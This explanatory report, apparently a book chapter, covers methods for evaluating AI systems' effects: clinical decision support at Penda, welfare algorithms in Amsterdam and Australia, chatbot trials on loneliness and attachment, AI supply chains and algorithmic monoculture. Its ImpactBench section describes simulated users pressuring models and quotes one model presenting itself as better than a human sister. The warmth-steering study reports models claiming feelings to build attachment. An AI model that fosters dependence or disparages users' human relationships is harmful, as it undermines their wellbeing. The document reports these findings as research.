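In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would provide the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The outcome data showing no benefit came four years later.

### Fewer errors and the same health at Penda

Penda's records show the middle of the path in more detail. AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning, which the clinician must acknowledge but can then pass without changing anything.

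In the 2025 study, half the clinicians saw these signals. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the warnings it would have shown. Penda could therefore compare how often visits in each group ended with a red warning unresolved. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the clinicians who could see the warnings were mostly not acting on them. Penda fixed the slow responses, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate then fell to 20% among those who saw the warnings and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

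Errors followed the same pattern. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the following weeks, they made 13% fewer. This is consistent with the idea that acting on the warnings prevents errors. Penda introduced the coaching and the faster software at about the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more.

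Better note-taking might account for some of the improvement, especially the 32% fall in errors in taking the patient's history. The doctors who judged the errors saw only the written record, so a clinician who examined a patient properly but did not record it could lose marks. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end compared with 490. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want independent evidence.

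The study also measured patient outcomes. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. The results also suggest that patients' behaviour is a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicine.

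Penda's staff also read all 12 safety reports from the study period, which included one death in each group. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician without the tool, and the hidden log contained several red warnings about the heart and lungs. An infant with low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had the tool. The software had recommended giving oxygen, but in those early weeks the warnings did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Reports like these can show where the tool fails, but not how many lives it would save. Success stories can't show that either. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that, thanks to the tool, she had caught an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. She did make the diagnosis, but she can only estimate whether she would have missed it without the tool.

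The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in treatment failure. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the estimate adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians suggested a benefit. The adjusted estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

The trial also measured the earlier links. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Clinicians with the tool still wrote better treatment plans. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason much of the good advice had no effect.

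Another reason is that about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without AI, so better care could raise that rate only slightly. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The tool may still be worth having because spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. The 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

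### Amsterdam's careful attempt

Amsterdam tried hard to do things properly with Smart Check, a system that used 15 pieces of data to decide whether an application for social assistance deserved further investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city trained it on past applications and piloted it from April to July 2023, with an employee checking the applications it flagged.

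Other institutions had been less careful than Amsterdam. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam did test for bias, found some and revised its model. The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that supports journalism, reports that some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system.

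Smart Check failed under favourable conditions, so its failure is more informative than one caused by a careless agency. It suggests that correcting a model on old data does not guarantee fair results for new applicants, who may differ from the old ones. It does not show that nobody could build a fair system. The city's pilot manager, Paul de Koning, had hoped that Smart Check would remove bias, while a critic saw "unfixable problems" in using such a system on real people, and one pilot cannot settle that disagreement.

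Small pilots make it particularly hard to tell bias from chance. Suppose a system wrongly flags 12% of 400 honest women and 8% of 400 honest men. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 8.2. The interval barely includes zero, so chance is still a plausible explanation. With 1,600 of each and the same rates, the interval would run from about 1.9 to 6.1, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

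Fraud detection also has a selective labels problem. If staff investigate only the flagged applications, nobody learns how much fraud the system missed. An evaluator can estimate this by having staff also investigate a random sample of the unflagged applications, without telling them which applications the system flagged.

Amsterdam's case is unusually well documented because journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* requested the records. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city released several versions of the model, along with data on its results for real applicants. Outsiders could therefore examine what changed between versions instead of relying on the city's account of why it stopped the project.

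### What an inquiry found out about Robodebt

Some of the most important evidence is in documents that institutions do not release willingly. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the Australian government demanded money from current and former welfare recipients by taking their annual income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and correctly claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The government could then demand repayment of benefits to which the person had been entitled.

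A trial could have compared this method with manual checks and counted the false debts, but it would not have shown why the government went ahead. A royal commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to cabinet left this out.

An inquiry of this kind can establish who knew what and when, and how a warning got lost. But it starts after people have been harmed, and its witnesses have reason to protect themselves. It also has no comparison group, so it is better at explaining decisions than at estimating their effects.

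### Applying one case to others

One objection to case studies is that findings from one institution may not apply to another. Wisconsin's school districts are heavily segregated by income, which is why facts about a school predict so much about its pupils. Perdomo and colleagues think their findings may hold in Minnesota or Illinois but warn against applying them to New York City. Wisconsin also has no commercial bail bond industry, so cash bail may work differently there than in most of the United States. Penda already audited its clinicians' work regularly, which probably left less for AI to improve than at an ordinary clinic.

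The objection is right that another county shouldn't expect exactly 13 fewer signature bonds per 100 people. But a case study can also identify a mechanism that researchers can test elsewhere. If Dane County's score failed because bail deters so few people, even a better score will fail wherever bail deters few people. Another county could estimate the share of people whom bail deters before paying for a score. If that share is 40% instead of 5%, the same shift in decisions would change the behaviour of about 5 people in 100 instead of fewer than 1, and a good score might be worth having.

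Griffin and colleagues are looking for both explanations at their other trial sites. So far, the wider evidence fits the first part of the Dane County account. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in judicial decisions and concluded that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This does not show whether bail deters people, because researchers cannot learn what different decisions would achieve from a tool that hardly changes what judges decide.

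A mechanism proposed after seeing the results will fit them, because it was chosen to, so it becomes convincing only if it predicts something new. At Penda, for example, researchers might suspect that patients did no better because clinicians ignored so many warnings. If so, getting clinicians to follow more of them should reduce treatment failures. Researchers could test this by giving every clinician the tool, coaching a randomly chosen half to follow its warnings, and writing down beforehand how large a fall in failures the theory predicts. This would be a better test than comparing clinicians who follow warnings with those who don't, because the first group may simply be more careful. If the coached clinicians follow far more warnings and their patients still do no better, something other than ignored warnings explains the original result.

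## Measuring effects on users and their relationships

Schools, courts and clinics keep records that let an evaluator see what decision followed a prediction. Nobody keeps such records of friendships or marriages, so researchers who study how chatbots affect these relationships have to collect their own data, usually by asking people the same questions repeatedly over several weeks.

A single conversation reveals little about how a chatbot affects users and their relationships, because loneliness, dependence and loss of skill build up gradually. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day may feel better that evening but, after months of doing so, call friends less often. Those friends, who may never have used a chatbot, also lose some of that contact.

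The size of an effect also depends on what people would otherwise have done. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. In another study, texting an AI companion daily helped less than texting a randomly assigned human peer daily, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

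### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants were meant to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

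Voice chatbots at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text chatbots, but these advantages shrank with heavy use. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence. Across all arms of the study, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less.

That last finding does not show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may chat more. Adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start helps, but it cannot account for later changes. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and chat more as a result. To isolate the effect of chatting time, researchers would have to randomise it, for example by asking some people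 to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

The trial also had no comparison group that went without ChatGPT. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less, but Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that the whole population may have changed in the same way. Their own 21-day trial of 183 people found that a companion chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships. However, a trial of that size with two equal groups will probably miss any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

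In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) returned to the OpenAI and MIT study to see whom people wanted to talk to about personal issues. Over the 28 days, preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when conversations turned personal. To the extent that this shift reflects the topics people were given rather than topics they chose, it is better evidence of a causal effect than the link between heavy use and loneliness.

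### Making the model warmer or colder

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford randomised the chatbot's own behaviour in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They found a direction in the internal activity of the model Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing an interest in the user. Adding this direction makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes it colder. They used five doses, set by a multiplier λ (lambda) that ranged from −1 to +1.

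In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, with a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, but attachment did not fade in the same way. People with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Warmth had no discernible effect on their emotional health or on their social health, which covers loneliness and ties to friends and family. This comparison of warm and cold AI doesn't show whether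 either is better than no AI.

To look for dependence, the researchers tracked whether each participant came to like the AI more or less and to want it more or less. They treated wanting it more while liking it less as a warning sign, and 23% of participants showed this pattern. That figure is not a rate of addiction, because everyone had to fall into one of four profiles and ordinary fluctuations in the ratings would put some people into this one.

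The difference between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the warning sign. This "number needed to harm" is 1 divided by the increase in risk, so 23 means an increase of just over 4 percentage points. Combining a warm model with emotional topics lowered the number to 11.

Other chatbots have had better results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app whose chatbot recommends short exercises based on wellbeing research. Students who got the app reported better mood and less loneliness than those who did not. Flourish is designed to get people to stop chatting and do something else, so these results may not apply to a chatbot designed to keep them talking.

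### Giving up AI for two weeks

Most people do not use AI for company, but everyday use could affect their social lives if, for example, they ask ChatGPT for a recipe instead of asking a parent. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with 625 American ChatGPT users, 84% of whom used it most often for productivity. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

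During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also met more people in person, and the gap in daily social contact widened as the study went on. The groups did not differ measurably in working time or general wellbeing. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

These effects are small, and the study needs repeating. Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, and those giving it up for 14 days may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. In the 14-day group 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, so the people who remained in each group may not have been comparable. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for this, but they could adjust only for what they knew about the people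 who left.

Giving up AI had about the same effect on loneliness however much time people said they spent with it each day. If the amount of use caused loneliness, heavy users should have benefited most. The effect was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines.

Longer studies lose even more people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and then again about a year later. It linked sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing, but only 37% of the users answered the second survey. The analysis corrects statistically for those who dropped out, but the correction depends on assumptions about why they did.

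### Disempowerment in real conversations

An AI company can search for uncommon problems in far more conversations than a trial could include. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs of disempowerment, which it defined as the potential for a conversation to leave people with false beliefs about reality, or to lead them to make value judgements that are not really their own or act against their values. This definition covers effects on individuals in particular situations, not a loss of influence by humanity as a whole.

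The researchers distinguished disempowerment potential, where a conversation could have such an effect, from actualised disempowerment, where the transcript contains signs that it did. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe disempowerment potential. When less severe cases were included, the rate was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Software development made up about 40% of use but carried minimal risk. Rates rose with "amplifying factors", such as a user's emotional attachment to Claude.

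Actualised disempowerment was less common than potential disempowerment, but it is hard to detect from transcripts. If Claude drafts a message ending a relationship, the user may send it word for word, rewrite it, or talk to their partner instead. The transcript doesn't show which happened unless the user comes back and mentions it. Even then, nobody knows whether the relationship would have ended anyway. Researchers could learn more by asking a random sample of consenting users a week later what they did and whether they regret it.

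### What ImpactBench scores

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) measures how models behave rather than how they affect people. It draws 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Each metric describes a behaviour judged good or bad for people by experts or in earlier research. A model should show 460 of these behaviours, such as encouraging healthy human relationships, and avoid the other 349, such as using pet names for the user.

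For each of the 809 metrics, one model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A second model played the user for up to six turns and tried to push the tested model into failing. A third judged whether the behaviour being measured occurred. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations. The tested models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%.

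In one conversation, the simulated user felt unheard by a sister and kept asking Gemini 3.7 Flash to compare itself with her. The model eventually called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". A developer would want to know about this, but no real user or relationship was involved. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they measure behavioural proxies rather than outcomes, and that failure rates under this kind of pressure do not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

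The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. This suggests that it can usually recognise the behaviours, but it doesn't measure whether the behaviours affect people's lives. The rankings depend on how the metrics are weighted. GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second at avoiding undesirable behaviour if every conversation counts equally, but fourth if every benchmark counts equally.

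To validate a metric, researchers would have to show that changing the behaviour it measures changes an outcome. They could make two versions of one model that differ on a single metric, randomly assign people to use one or the other for several months, and compare their loneliness or skills at the end. Comparing the ten models' scores with how lonely their users are would not be enough, because the models and their users differ in many other ways, and with only ten models even a correlation of 0.6 could be due to chance.

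Kirk and colleagues came close to doing this for relationship-seeking, and their results suggest that validation will be difficult. Warmth increased attachment but did not measurably change social health, so the same metric could predict attachment well and be useless for predicting social health. Attachment peaked at a moderate dose, λ = 0.5, and was lower at λ = 1. A pass-or-fail metric would probably fail both versions, even though people grew more attached to the milder one.

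Sample size is another obstacle. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people per arm, by the formula used earlier for the benefits agency's trial. Testing all 809 metrics separately would take about 2.5 million people, so researchers will have to choose the few that matter most.

### Partners, friends and children

The trials described so far relied on users' reports about themselves. A user may report that their marriage is going well while their partner feels ignored, so the evaluator should survey both. In a paired survey, the evaluator recruits couples, gives a chatbot to one partner in a randomly chosen group of them, and questions the two partners separately. The evaluator can then use difference-in-differences to estimate the effect on the non-users.

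An evaluator who pools both partners' answers should not treat 300 couples as 600 independent people. If partners' answers correlate at 0.5, the design effect is 1.5, and the 600 answers carry as much information as 400 independent ones. An evaluator could similarly pair parents with children, and might also ask a child's teacher about any changes.

Time-use diaries can show what people give up to spend time with a chatbot. It matters whether that is television or dinner with their family. Zhao and colleagues used short daily surveys to ask participants how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising and working. Daily surveys rely less on memory than a single survey at the end of a study.

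Network measures count a person's ties to others. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found that people who used companion chatbots more had smaller social networks, but it could not establish whether chatbots had replaced friends or made up for a lack of them. Counting ties before and after a randomised trial would help to answer that. To measure effects on friends as well, an evaluator could ask everyone in several student residences whom they turn to for help, give a chatbot to half the students in some of the residences, and ask again after a term. If students with the chatbot then name their neighbours less often, even neighbours who did not use it have lost some contact.

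The effects on other people can be good or bad. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 7.7% of the 14-day group's written answers mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. A friend might enjoy being asked, but a colleague might lose ten minutes of work. The study measured participants' working time but not their colleagues'.

Following people after access ends or returns shows whether an effect lasts. Two weeks after the ban, the 14-day group said they used AI less than the one-day group did, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. The 14-day group also felt more competent, though they had not felt this way when the ban ended. Feelings of competence don't measure skill, so an evaluator interested in loss of skill should have people do a task without AI at the start of the study and a similar one at the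 end.

### Consent

Some of these experiments lead people to grow attached to a chatbot and then remove it. Kirk and colleagues gave people a chatbot designed to befriend them, had reason to expect that some would grow attached, and took it away after a month. Participants gave informed consent and could press a "Report Harm" button to stop a session and alert the researchers. They also received weekly debriefs and, at the end, an explanation of the study and advice on human–AI relationships.

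A consent form should also warn people that taking part may change what they want. In two of Shi and colleagues' experiments, participants chose whether to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, but were then randomly assigned to one or the other. Those who talked to an AI became more willing to choose one in future, even if they had originally asked for a human. Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI, so a trial that assigns AI companions regardless of preference may underestimate how much they appeal to people who seek them out.

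Withholding AI raises other problems. Zhao and colleagues excluded anyone who would not give it up for $40 a week. This kept out some of the people who depend on AI most, but it also means the results may not apply to them. The 14-day group received an $80 bonus only if they complied, which gave anyone struggling a reason to carry on. A sudden ban would be hard to justify for people whose main confidant is a chatbot. Researchers could instead randomise encouragement, such as an offer of help with cutting down that people are free to refuse.

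Researchers should also protect users' partners and children. In a paired survey, each adult should consent separately, and researchers should keep each partner's answers from the other, because an honest answer about a marriage could start a fight or put someone in danger. Chat transcripts also often contain private details about people who do not know that a researcher might read them.

### Harms too rare for a trial

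Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young chatbot users. Harms this serious are probably rare, but a rare harm can still affect many people. Suppose that 0.10% of people have a mental health crisis in a given year, and that using a chatbot raises this to 0.15%. Among a billion users, that is 500,000 more people in crisis. To detect the rise, a trial needs this many people in each arm:

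n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the chatbot and p₂ is the rate with it. For 80% power, z₁ and z₂ are again 1.96 and 0.84. This gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.001498) ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 78,000

The trial has to be this large because only the people who have a crisis provide evidence of a difference. With 78,000 people per arm, we would expect 78 crises in one arm and 117 in the other. A year-long trial with 981 people, the number in the OpenAI and MIT study, would produce about one crisis. If no one had a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 981, or 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The same arithmetic applies to benefits, so a chatbot that prevented 500,000 crises would be just as hard to recognise.

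A trial of people at higher risk can be smaller. If their rate of crises rises from 2% to 3%, the same proportional increase, about 3,800 people per arm are enough. But researchers can least justify exposing these people to a possible harm. An evaluator could instead measure a more common warning sign, such as wanting a chatbot more while liking it less, but only after someone has shown that the sign predicts crises.

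A large chatbot company could easily run a trial with 78,000 people per arm by giving a new safeguard, such as a reminder to take a break, to a random selection of its users. However, it normally sees only what people type, and someone in hospital may type nothing, so the company would need users' permission to link their accounts to health records.

Researchers can also start from the harm, using a case-control study. They might compare 500 people who have had a crisis with 500 similar people who have not, and check how many in each group had used a chatbot heavily beforehand. This is practical even when the harm is very rare, but some people may turn to a chatbot because they are already becoming ill. Medical records and chat logs could help show whether the first symptoms came before the heavy use.

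## Measuring effects along supply chains and across markets

Trials and case studies usually follow one AI system and the people around it, but some effects arise only because many organisations buy from the same supplier or react to each other's software. To measure these effects, an evaluator has to study those organisations together. For example, a hiring tool that wrongly rejects one applicant in five does limited harm if other employers judge applicants differently, but far more if every employer's tool makes the same mistakes.

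### What an AI supply chain contains

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that contribute to an AI system. For an app that writes up doctors' appointments, for example, one company makes the chips and another rents out computers that contain them. A third uses those computers to train a general-purpose "base model" on a large collection of text. The app's developer adapts this model with records from two hospitals, and a clinic pays to use the app.

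*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar app as an example and represents such a chain as a directed graph. Each node is a component, such as a dataset or a model, and an arrow runs from each component to whatever a developer makes from it. A component's "ancestors" are all the components upstream of it, so the app's ancestors include the base model and the hospitals' records.

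One company can appear at several points in a supply chain. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes a typical case in which a single cloud provider runs an application's servers, sells it one AI service and supplies the computers behind another. If that provider fails, the application can lose its servers and both AI services at once.

### How to map one

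An evaluator can map the supply chain behind a single application by working backwards from the organisation that uses it. The evaluator asks the vendor which model and version the application runs on, who hosts it and what happens if it is unavailable, then asks the next supplier the same questions.

Mapping a whole industry this way would take too long. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, automated the job using public documents:

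1. They chose 36 major model developers and searched Google for news of their deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022.
2. They downloaded over 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs.
3. A language model read each document twice and extracted pairs of organisations, with the type of relationship, its direction and the evidence for it.
4. They merged different names for the same organisation, which left about 9,700.

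The researchers checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. Of these, 45 were right in every respect they checked, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that were no longer accessible.

The map can show how concentrated each part of the industry is. A common measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares. If four companies each have a quarter of a market, the HHI is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI, in this case four. Among 740 companies with reported ties involving chips and computing, Cen and colleagues found an HHI of 0.054, equivalent to about 18 equal-sized companies. For AI models, they found the equivalent of about 28 equal-sized companies among 1,204.

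These shares count reported relationships, not sales. A $10 billion contract can count the same as a small trial, and a partnership that journalists mention every month counts many times. Every search also started from one of the 36 developers, which, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge, makes those developers look more central than they would in a random sample of AI deals. The map is therefore more useful for finding out who supplies whom than for measuring market power.

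The choice of measure also matters. Google had the most ties overall, but the chip manufacturer TSMC ranked first among suppliers on a score designed to show which companies are furthest upstream. An evaluator worried about a chip shortage would care more about TSMC's position than Google's.

### What gets lost between the links

Organisations in a chain often know little about anyone more than a step or two away, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". They mention exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition and is sold to universities. Suppose such software fails to recognise some students because Amazon's service works poorly for people with darker skin. The university sees only that the software keeps flagging certain students. The software company may not know why, and Amazon may never hear about the problem.

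*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why users may not learn of a risk. A supplier may keep the risk confidential for commercial reasons, or may not know it has created one. The risk may also come from an interaction between components, as with the Mars Polar Lander, and appear only when someone uses the complete system. In that last case, it makes little sense to hold one company responsible for everything, but making each company responsible only for its own component leaves no one responsible for the interaction.

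Hopkins and colleagues studied how explanations become less accurate along an AI supply chain. For example, an employer may have to explain why it rejected an applicant when its hiring tool relies on other companies' software to read and score CVs. The employer can examine only its own tool, so it has to combine its explanation with its suppliers' explanations, each of which is slightly wrong. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, the possible error grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If an error can double at each step, one that starts in the first of five components can become 2⁴ = 16 times as large by the last, and errors introduced along the way add to the total.

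They then simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data. As chains got longer, the combined explanations differed more from explanations made with access to the whole system. A person who followed the combined explanation had to change more about themselves to get a different decision. The simulations show that an applicant can get bad advice even when every supplier's explanation is fairly accurate. Real hiring tools are much more complicated than these networks, so the results don't establish how misleading actual explanations are.

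### Measuring dependence

Once an evaluator has a map, the next step is to measure how much would go wrong if a supplier failed, changed its product or raised its prices. Suppose 20 hospitals buy software for summarising patients' notes from five vendors, each of which supplies four hospitals. Four of the five vendors use the same base model:

| What the evaluator counts | Shares of the 20 hospitals | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
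|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 20% each | 0.20 | 5 |
| Base models | 80% and 20% | 0.68 | About 1.5 |

Someone who looked only at the hospitals' contracts would conclude that they had spread their risk well.

The effect of an outage depends on what staff can do without the software. If each hospital needs 100 summaries an hour and staff can write 40 by hand, each falls behind by 60 an hour, and a six-hour failure of the shared model delays 16 × 60 × 6 = 5,760 summaries. If the four vendors used separate models, a six-hour failure of one would affect four hospitals and delay 1,440. Four such failures on different days would delay as many summaries in total, but the unaffected hospitals could lend staff or take patients. Average downtime is the same in both cases, so it misses much of the danger of a shared model. Hospitals can test how many summaries staff can write by hand by switching the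 software off for an hour on a planned day.

Model updates need a different test. The evaluator can run the same patient notes through every vendor's product before and after each update, and count how many summaries change in ways that matter to a doctor. An update can improve the base model's benchmark scores and still break a product that relied on a quirk of the old version. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a downstream developer may be unable to reverse such a change without switching suppliers.

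The cost of switching models includes adapting and retesting the product as well as the price of the new model. Vendors often guess how long this work will take, so it is better to have one vendor try a switch and record how long the new model takes to match the old one on the same notes.

### Chinese models in American companies

A report published in November 2026 by two committees of the US House of Representatives includes figures on switching (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In it, the committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, argue that American companies risk becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models, whose numerical values anyone can download, adapt and run. In the foreword, they compare these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread through American telephone networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress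 later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, rename it and put it in other products without disclosing where it came from.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own-brand model on one from China's Moonshot AI, and that this became public only when an independent developer recognised it. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for them, so an evaluator who measured dependence by spending would miss this use.

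Download counts are also a poor measure of how much a model is used. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that House committees put Chinese models' share of downloads from the leading collection of open models at 41%. But a developer may download ten models to try them and keep none, and Airbnb can serve all its guests from one copy.

The most useful evidence came from the delivery company DoorDash, which had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but said it could switch away from Chinese models in most other uses almost immediately. This supports the chairmen's warning for the embedded model but weakens it for most of the other uses. The estimates are DoorDash's own, and the committees examined only three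 companies, so the evidence doesn't establish how dependent American business is as a whole.

The risk also depends on what the companies would use instead. A US developer that hosts its own model can raise the price or withdraw it, whereas a downloaded model keeps working even if its maker changes the terms for later versions. Airbnb's assistant runs on servers in the United States, so an outage in China would not necessarily stop it. A company could still lose access to improved versions, and measuring switching time doesn't detect hidden security flaws.

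The chairmen want an "AI bill of materials" that would help buyers identify the models inside a product. This is one of the report's 12 recommendations, along with a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). In August, China's state-run Global Times had already quoted Chinese industry experts who called the investigation politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. A bill of materials would be useful whichever side is right, because measuring dependence on a model requires knowing which products contain it.

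### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, so that their errors coincide. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crops if all the plants are alike. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even in normal times, and even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

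In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good, and chance decides which firm picks first. A human recruiter ranks the good applicant first 50% of the time and last otherwise. An algorithm ranks the good applicant first 70% of the time and last otherwise.

If both firms use the algorithm, the good applicant gets a job 70% of the time, because both firms make the same mistake whenever the algorithm is wrong. If each firm uses its own recruiter and the recruiters' errors are independent, the good applicant misses out only when both recruiters are wrong, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. The good applicant therefore gets a job 75% of the time, even though each recruiter is less accurate than the algorithm.

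Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter while the other keeps using the algorithm, though. When both use the algorithm, each has a 35% chance of hiring the good applicant, and a firm that switched back alone would have only a 32.5% chance. A test would correctly show that the algorithm beats a recruiter, and each firm would be right to prefer it, but both would do better if neither used it.

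### The homogenisation ratio

Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied what monoculture does to individuals. They call it outcome homogenisation when the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. One can measure this by comparing the share of people whom everyone fails with the share expected if errors were independent:

Homogenisation ratio = observed share failed by all ÷ product of the individual failure rates

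Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants. If their errors are independent, all three wrongly reject the same applicant in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If the actual share is 8%, the ratio of actual to expected is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10. An auditor who tested each employer's tool separately would find a 20% error rate either way, even though all three employers wrongly reject ten times as many people when the share is 8%.

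The ratio can be a poor guide to the amount of harm. If better tools cut each employer's error rate to 10%, independent errors would shut out 0.1% of applicants. If the real share is 3%, the ratio has risen from 10 to 30 even though far fewer people are shut out. An evaluator should report both the ratio and the share of applicants whom every employer rejects.

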